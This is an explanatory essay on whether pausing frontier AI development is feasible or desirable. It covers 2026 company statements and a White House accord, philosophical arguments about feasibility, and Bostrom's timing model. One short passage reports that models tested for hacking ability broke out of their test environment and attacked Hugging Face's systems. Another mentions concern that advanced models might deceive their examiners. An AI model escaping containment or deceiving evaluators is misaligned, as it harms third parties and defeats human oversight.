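# Is pausing advanced AI development too hard, or wrong to attempt? Feasibility objections and the argument that someone will build it anyway

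## What a pause would mean and how the debate reached its present state

A pause in AI development means stopping work on AI systems above some level of capability or computing power, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. Proposals for a pause concern the frontier, meaning the most capable systems and the few companies that build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States and their competitors in China. Most other AI work would continue. The idea reached a wide public in 2023 through an open letter. By the end of 2026, the heads of several frontier companies were asking for slower development, though not for a stop. A common objection to a stop was that it could not be done.

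The main fear behind the proposals is loss of control. Developers cannot yet reliably make a capable system pursue the goals they intend, a problem researchers call alignment. A powerful system with other goals might do great damage before anyone could correct it. Criminals could also misuse a model that can find flaws in software or help design a pathogen. Both dangers grow if AI takes over designing its successors (recursive self-improvement), because capabilities might then rise faster than people could test or secure the systems. Opponents of a pause answer that it would delay medical and economic benefits, that it could hand the lead to China, and that safety researchers learn most from advanced models. Some expect a pause to shift development towards countries and laboratories that care less about safety.

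### Who stops, what stops, for how long, and until when

People who call for a pause may want quite different things. The best-known request is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Training is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities, so people could have kept using existing models during the pause. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key actor, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter included no plan for what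 to do if the protocols were not ready after six months.

Other proposals differ first in who would stop. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops regardless of what others do. In a coordinated pause, each party stops on condition that the others do too. A company can stop alone without anyone's agreement, but doing so gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. Coordination removes much of that disadvantage but adds the difficulty of verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping their promises.

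A pause can apply to training, deployment (the release of a finished model to users) or research. Anthropic has recently adopted limited restraints on all three. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. It had also suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public. It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Smaller-scale research inside the company continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

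A group of researchers has proposed a pause further up the supply chain, in chip manufacturing. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group describe a "hardwired pause", under which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models but continue making chips that can run only already approved models. Users would keep the benefits of existing AI, and the researchers think the arrangement could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

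Some of the sharpest criticism of the 2023 letter concerned the length of the proposed pause, and much of it came from people who shared the signatories' fears. Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate among forecasters and activists who all thought AI dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's review of the debate, the organisers found nobody to argue for a plain six-month pause, though many of the participants had signed the letter. Most people thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month pause might not delay them. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and when it ended developers could use the better hardware to make one large jump instead of advancing in small steps and correcting faults along the way. Participants called this a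 compute overhang, where compute means the computing power used to train or run a model. The pause would also most affect the companies most willing to obey it, presumably the careful ones.

Some participants preferred a "surgical" pause, which developers would begin just before AI becomes dangerous. Researchers could then study the most advanced models, and the pause could last nearly as long as the leader's advantage over its rivals. If the West were two years ahead of China, for example, it could stop for slightly less than two years. A single leading lab could in theory do this alone, but it might misjudge when AI was about to become dangerous or how far behind its rivals were.

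A pause can also end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. David Manheim, another participant, suggested an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would examine new frontier models for dangerous abilities. A regulatory pause would last until governments had set up such an agency. People who expect advanced models to deceive their examiners find this too weak, and some of them want a total stop. The Future of Life Institute has since moved towards stricter terms. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with 134,015 signatures, calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human beings, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for letting them. Nobody can say when, or whether, those conditions would be met. Even a total stop has a practical limit, because chips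 and training methods keep improving and an ordinary computer might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten could imagine such a stop gaining a few decades.

Pacing, unlike a pause, would slow the improvement of capabilities without stopping development. In practice the two overlap. Anthropic's six-week delay, which headline writers have called a pause, stops one training run but only slows the company. The distinction matters because most of the company leaders who spoke up in 2026 endorsed pacing, and several added that they did not mean a halt.

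### From the open letter to the White House accord

The six-month pause that the 2023 signatories had asked for did not happen. The companies' position began to shift visibly in the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic published a report on how far AI was already speeding up its research, and wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The headline of Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) overstates this position. Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that a real pause would require several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could check.

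On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) gives a full account.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people soon signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world had no means of slowing the whole frontier together. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did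 not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The statement's narrowness helps explain why so many people signed it, since people who agreed on little else could do so. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Andrew Trask compared the names with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's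 and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Senior staff signed at much higher rates, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

On 12 September Amodei went further than the statement had, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models, starting with outside evaluators inside each company and working towards agreements among democratic countries and then with rivals such as China. Within days Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had voiced support, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. They supported slower progress rather than a halt. Amodei had written that he did not mean halting model training, and on 14 September Altman wrote that progress would stay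 fast but should be slower than it could otherwise be, in posts that Exame quoted in *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). However, OpenAI disclosed in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at a real competitive disadvantage.

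President Donald Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. His administration responded to the summer's incidents with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole process and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

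None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord names no level of capability that would require extra safeguards and no audit result that would require a company to stop training. The Hindustan Times noted in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* that it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court; the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The text leaves room for later laws, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord contains no agreement to slow down, though outside auditors could one day help to verify one.

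The latest moves came on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay announcing Anthropic's delay and proposing federal legislation on the pace of development. Hours later OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to exceed human intelligence, which could be loosened as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the models. This is closer to a conditional pause than anything in the accord, since a developer that failed the test would have to wait. It is still a proposal, and OpenAI maintains in the same document that building smarter AI is imperative.

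The leaders of the frontier companies now say openly that development may be going too fast, but they still reject a halt, and their different reasons for rejecting it are easy to confuse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. The last two are reasons not to want a pause at all. The first matters only if authoritarian states would continue while others stopped, which is a prediction about what an agreement could achieve. Even if such a prediction is correct, it may settle less than it appears to. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten observed in 2023 that arguments for the impossibility of a pause mostly do not count against attempting one, because governments could open negotiations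 and sign a treaty only if enough others signed.

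## The difference between a hard goal and a wrong one

Amodei's phrase "infeasible and undesirable" joins two objections that call for different evidence, and opponents of a pause often add a third.

The feasibility objection is that a pause would probably fail even if governments or companies seriously attempted it. This is a prediction, so the relevant evidence concerns whether rivals would join, whether inspectors could find a hidden training run, and how well states have kept similar promises.

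The desirability objection is that a pause would be bad or wrong even if it succeeded. Its strength depends on how many people would die waiting for medicines that AI would have found sooner, how much safer the eventual systems would be, and what powers governments would need to enforce the pause. Forecasts about whether countries could negotiate a pause don't bear on these questions.

According to the backfire objection, an attempt to pause that failed or only partly succeeded would leave things worse than no attempt. For instance, careful companies might stop while careless ones took the lead. To support this objection, a critic has to describe such a failure and compare it with what would happen if nobody tried. Low odds of success are not enough, since many attempts fail and leave things roughly as they were.

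Asking whether an objector would support a pause that was certain to succeed helps to tell the two objections apart. Someone who would support it is worried about feasibility or backfire, and a good method of verification ought to change their mind. The same method ought to alarm someone who would still object, because they think the pause itself is undesirable. The question has to specify the pause, including its length and how governments would enforce it, because a person might welcome two years of inspections at large data centres and reject permanent surveillance of every computer on Earth.

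People sometimes dismiss a pause without raising any objection to it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) described a "quasi-taboo" on the subject among people who feared that AI might cause human extinction. They usually answered "of course not" to the idea of slowing AI down, then avoided thinking about it further. Grace suspected that they disliked obstructing the work of friends at AI companies, felt uncomfortable siding with the Luddites, or pictured sabotage and terrorism rather than lobbying. None of these reactions is evidence about whether a pause would work or do good.

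Nicholas Southwood observes in *The feasibility issue* that once people judge a proposal infeasible, they tend not to consider it at all. He thinks they should be wary of this habit because such judgments are often mistaken. People call a proposal infeasible when they mean that it is unlikely to happen or that it is wrong. They also reject a whole proposal after considering only one version of it. For example, someone may declare a carbon-neutral economy infeasible after considering only one without higher petrol prices. Someone could just as easily conclude that a pause without intrusive inspections cannot work, and then say that no pause can.

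### What "ought implies can" excuses

Many feasibility objections rest on an old principle of moral philosophy, that "ought" implies "can". In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) states it as the claim that an agent is obligated at a given time to do only what the agent has the ability and opportunity to do at that time. On this principle, nobody has a duty to bring about a pause if nobody can.

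The principle excuses only inability. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, David Estlund (2011) accepts it for the sake of argument but notes that people often stretch it. The fact that someone won't do something doesn't mean they can't. In *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), Estlund gives the example that he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he easily could. He counts people as able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. Mere possibility isn't enough, since anyone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but nobody can do it at will.

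Estlund argues that people are not excused from doing something because they cannot bring themselves to try. He imagines Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road and pleads that he is too selfish to do otherwise. This is plainly no excuse, and it would still be no excuse if every other person made the same plea. If that is right, "the companies will never agree to stop" may be an accurate forecast without excusing the companies.

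Some philosophers think this view is too strict. Southwood describes a case in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and so cannot try to save someone from drowning. He would succeed if he tried, yet many people hesitate to say that he can do it. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects more broadly that asking what would happen if people tried leaves out whatever prevents them from trying. In *Reply to Wiens*, Estlund (2015) defends his position against the philosopher David Wiens, who had challenged the step from "can't bring himself to" to "still can". Whether someone can pause AI development depends largely on the obstacle. A chief executive lacks the power to halt a training run if her investors would replace her first, but she is in Bill's position if she could halt it and would rather win the race.

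Estlund is defending standards of justice, and he calls any practical proposal worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. A pause is a practical proposal. His argument therefore supports the claim that if developers ought to stop, they still ought to even when they won't, but it doesn't show that anyone should spend ten years campaigning for a treaty.

### Feasibility as a chance of success

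Making that decision requires knowing how likely success is. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Holly Lawford-Smith defines two precise senses of the term. In the binary sense, an outcome O is feasible if some agent has an available action A for which P(O | A) > 0, meaning that O has some chance of happening given A. In the scalar sense, which allows for degrees, an outcome's feasibility is its probability given the best action available.

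Two kinds of obstacle correspond to these two senses. Hard constraints make an outcome impossible. They include the laws of logic and nature, as well as temporary limits such as the most money or labour anyone could raise for a project. Soft constraints, mainly economic systems, political institutions and culture, only make success less likely, and people can sometimes loosen them over time. No law of nature compels anyone to train a frontier model, so a temporary pause is clearly possible, and the dispute is about how likely it is to succeed. A permanent stop is more doubtful because training may become very cheap.

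Lawford-Smith thinks political argument should rely mostly on the scalar sense of feasibility, and weigh how feasible an outcome is alongside its value and the risks of pursuing it. A very good outcome may therefore be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely, and a likely one may still not be worth pursuing. She also distinguishes how feasible something is from how much effort it takes. A man might exhaust himself staging his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage, but the performance would still be within his power. Betting all one's money on black at a casino takes no effort, but the chance of doubling it is slightly less than half.

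Southwood illustrates a similar account, on which something is feasible for an agent who would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. On this account, the Australian government could resettle refugees in Australia even if it is determined not to, but it could not eradicate recreational drugs even if it tried hard. People who call a pause infeasible sometimes mean that the will is lacking, and sometimes that no government could suppress cheating. Only the second difficulty would count against feasibility for a government deciding whether to try.

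Feasibility also depends on who is acting. Lawford-Smith doesn't count an agent's own reluctance as making an action less feasible, but does count the reluctance of others. Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans emigrate, but because he won't, Australia has little chance of taking them in. Similarly, Chinese reluctance would make a coordinated pause less feasible for the United States, and vice versa. Grace therefore concludes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, China is very well placed to propose them.

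No single agent, however, could try to bring about a coordinated pause on everyone's behalf. Southwood notes that even if every member of a group could do its part, the members might not be able to work together. In an example from Estlund, a patient will die unless one surgeon, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound, but both will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice should not cut, because without stitches the patient would die in agony, and Patch has nothing to stitch. Still, each must act if the other does, and it ought to be the case that both do. Estlund calls this a plural requirement. A company could likewise be right not to stop alone even if all the companies ought to stop together.

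### Professor Procrastinate

A good goal can even be a bad thing to start on. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, introduced by Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) in 1978 and taken up by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to write the review but, after agreeing, would not.

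Philosophers called possibilists think the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing the professor can do. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think the professor ought to decline. As they explain in a passage in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they judge an option by what the agent would do after adopting it.

Jackson and Pargetter also hold that the professor ought to agree and write the review. This is consistent with a duty to decline, because a duty to do two things together need not include a duty to do one of them alone. Estlund compares the case to steak and steak sauce. It is good to have both, but whether it is good to have the sauce depends on whether there will be any steak. Jackson and Pargetter add that the professor can still do everything required. The duty to decline applies only because the professor would not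 write the review after agreeing. If the professor had agreed and written it, that duty would not have existed.

A blog post, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), changes the case so that the professor is overwhelmingly likely, but not certain, to fail. Even if the professor went on to write the review, failure would still have been overwhelmingly likely at the moment of decision, so Jackson and Pargetter's solution no longer works. The blogger concludes that the professor ought simply to decline, although it would be desirable for the professor to agree and then write the review.

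This chancy case is closer to a pause, because nobody knows in advance how a pause will turn out. Agreeing to write the review corresponds to starting a pause, and writing it corresponds to keeping the pause going until it has achieved its purpose. Agreeing and then not writing it corresponds to the outcome that people who make the backfire objection fear, a pause that some companies begin and others ignore, or that everyone abandons halfway. One can consistently believe that the world ought to start a pause and keep to it, and that nobody should start one now. Estlund similarly says that a society may have a duty to build institutions and comply with them, but arguably has no duty to build them if it won't comply.

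But it matters who makes this argument. Southwood says that an editor may reasonably decide not to send Procrastinate a paper because he is unreliable, but that it is quite another thing for Procrastinate to decline it for that reason. The head of an AI company who predicts that companies would break a pause is in the editor's position when she speaks of her rivals, but in Procrastinate's when she speaks of her own company.

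Governments can escape part of the professor's problem by making a treaty conditional on enough other signatures, though a signatory might still cheat later.

### How low can the odds be?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the three objections are related. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if nobody attempts a pause and 5% if a pause succeeds, and that a serious attempt has a 10% chance of success. If a failed attempt leaves the risk unchanged, trying reduces the overall risk by 10% of 15 percentage points, from 20% to 18.5%. Leaving aside other downsides, the attempt is worth making despite a 90% chance of failure.

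Now let failure add to the risk. Failure happens 90% of the time, so the attempt breaks even when 0.9 times the added risk equals 1.5 points, which is when failure adds about 1.7 points. If failure would push the risk above roughly 21.7%, it is better not to try. In general, the attempt pays as long as

p × gain from success > (1 − p) × harm from failure,

where p is the chance of success. With the same invented gain of 15 points, the limits are as follows.

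| Chance of success | Expected gain (points) | Most that failure can add before the attempt stops paying (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 5 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 15 |

The lower the odds that an attempt to pause succeeds, the easier it is to argue that trying would backfire. If the chance of success is 1%, even a small harm from failure can make the attempt a mistake. But a critic who has argued only that the odds are low still needs to estimate that harm, because if failure is harmless, any chance of success favours trying, leaving aside the effort involved.

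Someone who holds the desirability objection might think a successful pause would delay so many cures and so much prosperity that the loss is as bad as 19 points of catastrophe risk. Success would cut the risk by 15 points, so it would leave the world 4 points worse off than no pause. If a failed attempt does no harm, an attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected loss of 0.4 points. The expected loss rises to 2 points at a 50% chance and 4 points if success is certain. On this view, better verification and signs of Chinese goodwill make the attempt worse, because they make success more likely.

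When critics call a pause both impossible and terrible, the first objection weakens the second. The surer they are that a pause will never happen, the less reason they have to fear its consequences, unless the attempt itself does harm.

### Two arguments about ambition and world government

Grace's essay opens with an imagined conversation. Some people fear that AI will kill everyone, so they set out to design a perfectly good superintelligence. When someone says this sounds ambitious, they answer that it is important and that they are very clever. After fifteen years they give up. Someone then suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI from being built, and they reply that coordinating so many people would be delusional.

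She complains that people met enormous difficulties in alignment research with enormous efforts, but treated difficulty in coordination as a reason not to begin. She writes that if Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had taken the same "can't do attitude" to alignment, he would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

The objections she had collected are of all three kinds. Some people told her that it was practically impossible to persuade enough people of the danger, a feasibility objection. Others thought a delay would be undesirable because advanced AI would protect humanity from other threats. Others feared that a slowdown would backfire by holding back the most careful companies and letting reckless ones get there first. Steven Byrnes, whom she quotes, combined the feasibility and backfire objections. He thought that regulation to slow research would fail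 because everyone likes science, jobs and cures, and that the effort would be "massively counterproductive" because AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies. Either claim could be true without the other, since a campaign could fail without annoying anyone or succeed and still cause lasting resentment.

Grace answers the concern about resentment by arguing that many AI researchers share the fear that AI could destroy humanity. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys she cites put the chance at 5–10%. She adds that people outside the safety community, who would have no friendships at AI companies to damage, could also do the campaigning.

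Grace also suspected people of treating any delay short of forever as worthless, and any regulation that missed a single project as useless. In Lawford-Smith's terms, they were asking a yes-or-no question when they needed to ask a question of degree. Grace acknowledged that huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, but she thought that could still be worthwhile. Safety research would continue in that time, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic.

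The double standard is real, but that doesn't show which standard is right, since one could also resolve it by becoming more pessimistic about alignment. A small team can solve a technical problem without the permission of people who disagree with it, whereas a pause needs the agreement of many such people, or power over them. A failed pause might also do harm, while a failed research project often wastes little besides the researchers' time. Grace claims only that it is far from obvious that coordination is much harder than alignment, and her argument for that is convincing. She says she could go either way on whether any near-term attempt to slow AI is a good idea, though she tentatively guesses yes. The silence she described has largely ended since the *Pacing the Frontier* statement.

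In the 2023 online debate on pausing, Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would need something like a world government, which might become totalitarian. One commenter replied that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely and that a push for a pause would raise the risk only slightly, since states would almost certainly give up the pause rather than submit to totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that readers could take his point as a claim either that an indefinite pause was infeasible or about how bad the consequences of trying might be. He thought either reading should lower their opinion of advocating one.

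Barnett was right that both readings count against the campaign, but they cannot both count heavily. If states would never accept a world government, the campaign will probably fail and the tyranny will not arise. If they might accept one, the tyranny is a serious danger, but an indefinite pause is also more achievable than it seemed. Barnett's evidence supported the second possibility: about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, governments have grown greatly over two centuries, and human societies have tended to merge into larger units. Because these facts make a world state more plausible, they strengthen his warning about tyranny and weaken any claim that the pause could not happen.

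The test gives a clear result in Barnett's case. He would have opposed an indefinite pause even if success were guaranteed, because he thought its costs outweighed its benefits. He said he was quite uncertain about a brief pause. His critic thought that pushing for a pause would do most of its good by bringing about something less than an indefinite one. Barnett objected that people should be very suspicious of anyone who campaigns for a bad policy in the hope of getting a different, good one. The critic denied having called an indefinite pause bad, and said that it depended on the definition.

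### The cost of trying

Barnett also said in the same exchange that different policies compete for attention. This is the best reply to anyone who treats low odds as irrelevant, because a person who would welcome a pause may still do better to work on something else. One safety researcher who responded to Grace's essay said that, for them personally, putting limited resources into good alignment techniques seemed better than trying to prevent advanced AI.

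In the invented example, suppose the people and money behind the attempt could instead cut the risk by 2 points through better security and alignment work. They should then go to that work, because the attempt's expected reduction is only 1.5 points. But the comparison is fair only if the alternative gets the same scrutiny, since alignment work might fail too. A plan with a 5% chance of cutting the risk by 20 points has an expected reduction of only 1 point.

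The answer also varies from person to person. A researcher who would have to abandon a promising project to campaign for a treaty gives up a great deal, while a diplomat already discussing AI with foreign governments gives up much less by asking on what terms they would stop. Low odds alone don't give either of them a reason to oppose other people's attempts.

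## The case that AI development should not be paused even if it could be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of advanced AI, has made the most detailed argument that even a successful pause could do more harm than good.

### What waiting costs people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so never building one would also mean that nearly everyone now alive dies. He compares building it to heart surgery that may kill the patient at once but offers the only chance of surviving the disease, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette.

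The simplest version of the model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. The two sides are equal when x is about 97%. Most of that startling figure comes from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

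A second version asks how long to wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes about 5 percentage points of risk. But the model also gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying in any year (one in 40), and whoever dies loses a 50% chance of a very long life, which costs about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worth it. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and the best moment to launch comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is down to about 19%. In general the best delay is

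t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the starting risk, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is zero or negative, it is best to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
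| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. They also appeal more to people who care less about the distant future. Discounting the future by 3% a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. A dislike of gambling with one's life also favours delay, as does the prospect of anti-ageing medicine without superintelligence. But giving extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

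The shorter delays in the table are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. This is lower than the 2.5% used in the formula because most people alive today are far from old age. With 0.8% instead, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year increases from eight months to about eleven years.

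Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study but have not yet released it widely. In one version of his model, if that stage is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, it is best to pause for about nine months once the stage arrives. If people can also choose how fast to get there, it is often best to hurry. The model therefore favours a short pause later over a pause today. But Bostrom assumes that this learning cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that, and nobody has measured either rate. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

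### The people the calculation leaves out

The model counts only people alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this omits everyone who would never be born if AI destroyed humanity, even though they were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom has told other critics that he would defend the narrower view only as part of a more plausible one, not as correct all things considered.

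Counting future generations changes the answer enormously, because the main reason not to wait becomes the chance that something else destroys humanity first, rather than the deaths of individuals in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed AI risk against such background dangers and found that humanity might rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent, while selfish people should accept more. Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it makes sense to wait 29 years, until the risk is about 1%. Bostrom's table gives eight months under the same assumptions about AI risk.

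Haggstrom also doubts that people alive today would accept the risks the model justifies. He expects that most of them, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find even 1% absurd. He cites no survey, but the model does have some repellent implications. One reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that its reasoning would justify killing 97% of people outright so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

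### Whether slowing AI is a kind of killing

The investor Marc Andreessen made a blunter moral claim in an October 2023 manifesto, writing that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). A columnist in Fortune (2023) asked the next day whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end.

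The columnist's first question now has a better answer. A pause at the frontier would not affect specialised medical software, but it would delay the systems that would produce the cures Bostrom hopes for. The second question is a stronger objection to Andreessen's argument. If preventable deaths are murder, so are the deaths that follow from releasing a dangerous system too early. Drug regulators also hold back treatments that turn out to work, and few people call them murderers, because untested drugs kill people too.

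If a six-month pause delayed every life-saving result of AI by six months, at most about 31 million people who might have lived would die, or 0.4% of the world's population. A pause that reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points would therefore, on average, save more people alive today than would die from the delay, even without counting future generations.

That sum assumes that a pause would make AI safer. Two company heads who opposed a slowdown in September 2026 thought the market would make AI safer without one. According to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that customers will choose models they can trust and that companies face heavy liability for harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told companies to run as fast as they could, but to stop if a product seemed out of control. A company may well lose business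 if its model deletes a customer's files, but the market gives much less protection against a rare disaster, which a company may not foresee and could never pay for.

### The power needed to enforce a long pause

Barnett's fear of tyranny, from the 2023 debate, depends on a forecast that training AI will become much cheaper. He wrote that the price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and cited an estimate that better algorithms in computer vision halved the computing power needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued for ten years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers as well as large data centres, and stop researchers from sharing better methods, which Barnett pointed out is ordinarily free speech.

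Countries would also have strong reasons to cheat. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, he noted, and a country that built advanced AI alone would gain far more than a tax haven does. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he called this uncertain. The damage from such a state might outlast the pause, just as communist rule still affects how people vote in eastern Germany.

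People still make this objection. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that in November the entrepreneur Max Hodak responded to the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's call for a pause by saying that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state".

The same trends make the objection much weaker against a short pause. After six months the $1 billion training run would still cost about $550 million, and after two years about $90 million. Few groups could spend that much, and even fewer could do it secretly. A pause that also covered chip-making and large experiments would slow the fall in costs. Another participant in the 2023 debate thought it would be much easier to ban such research than to build a police state. Barnett could answer that small teams produce much of the progress in algorithms, and that stopping them would require that level of surveillance. He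 is probably right about a pause meant to last for generations.

A freeze might also leave too much power with the leading companies. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models argues that whoever had the strongest model when an industry-wide freeze began would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. His argument applies to a freeze that keeps every company at its current level of capability. If a pause applied only above a fixed level, the leaders would have to stop there while his institute caught up, though they would keep their money and customers.

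### Whether a pause would ever end

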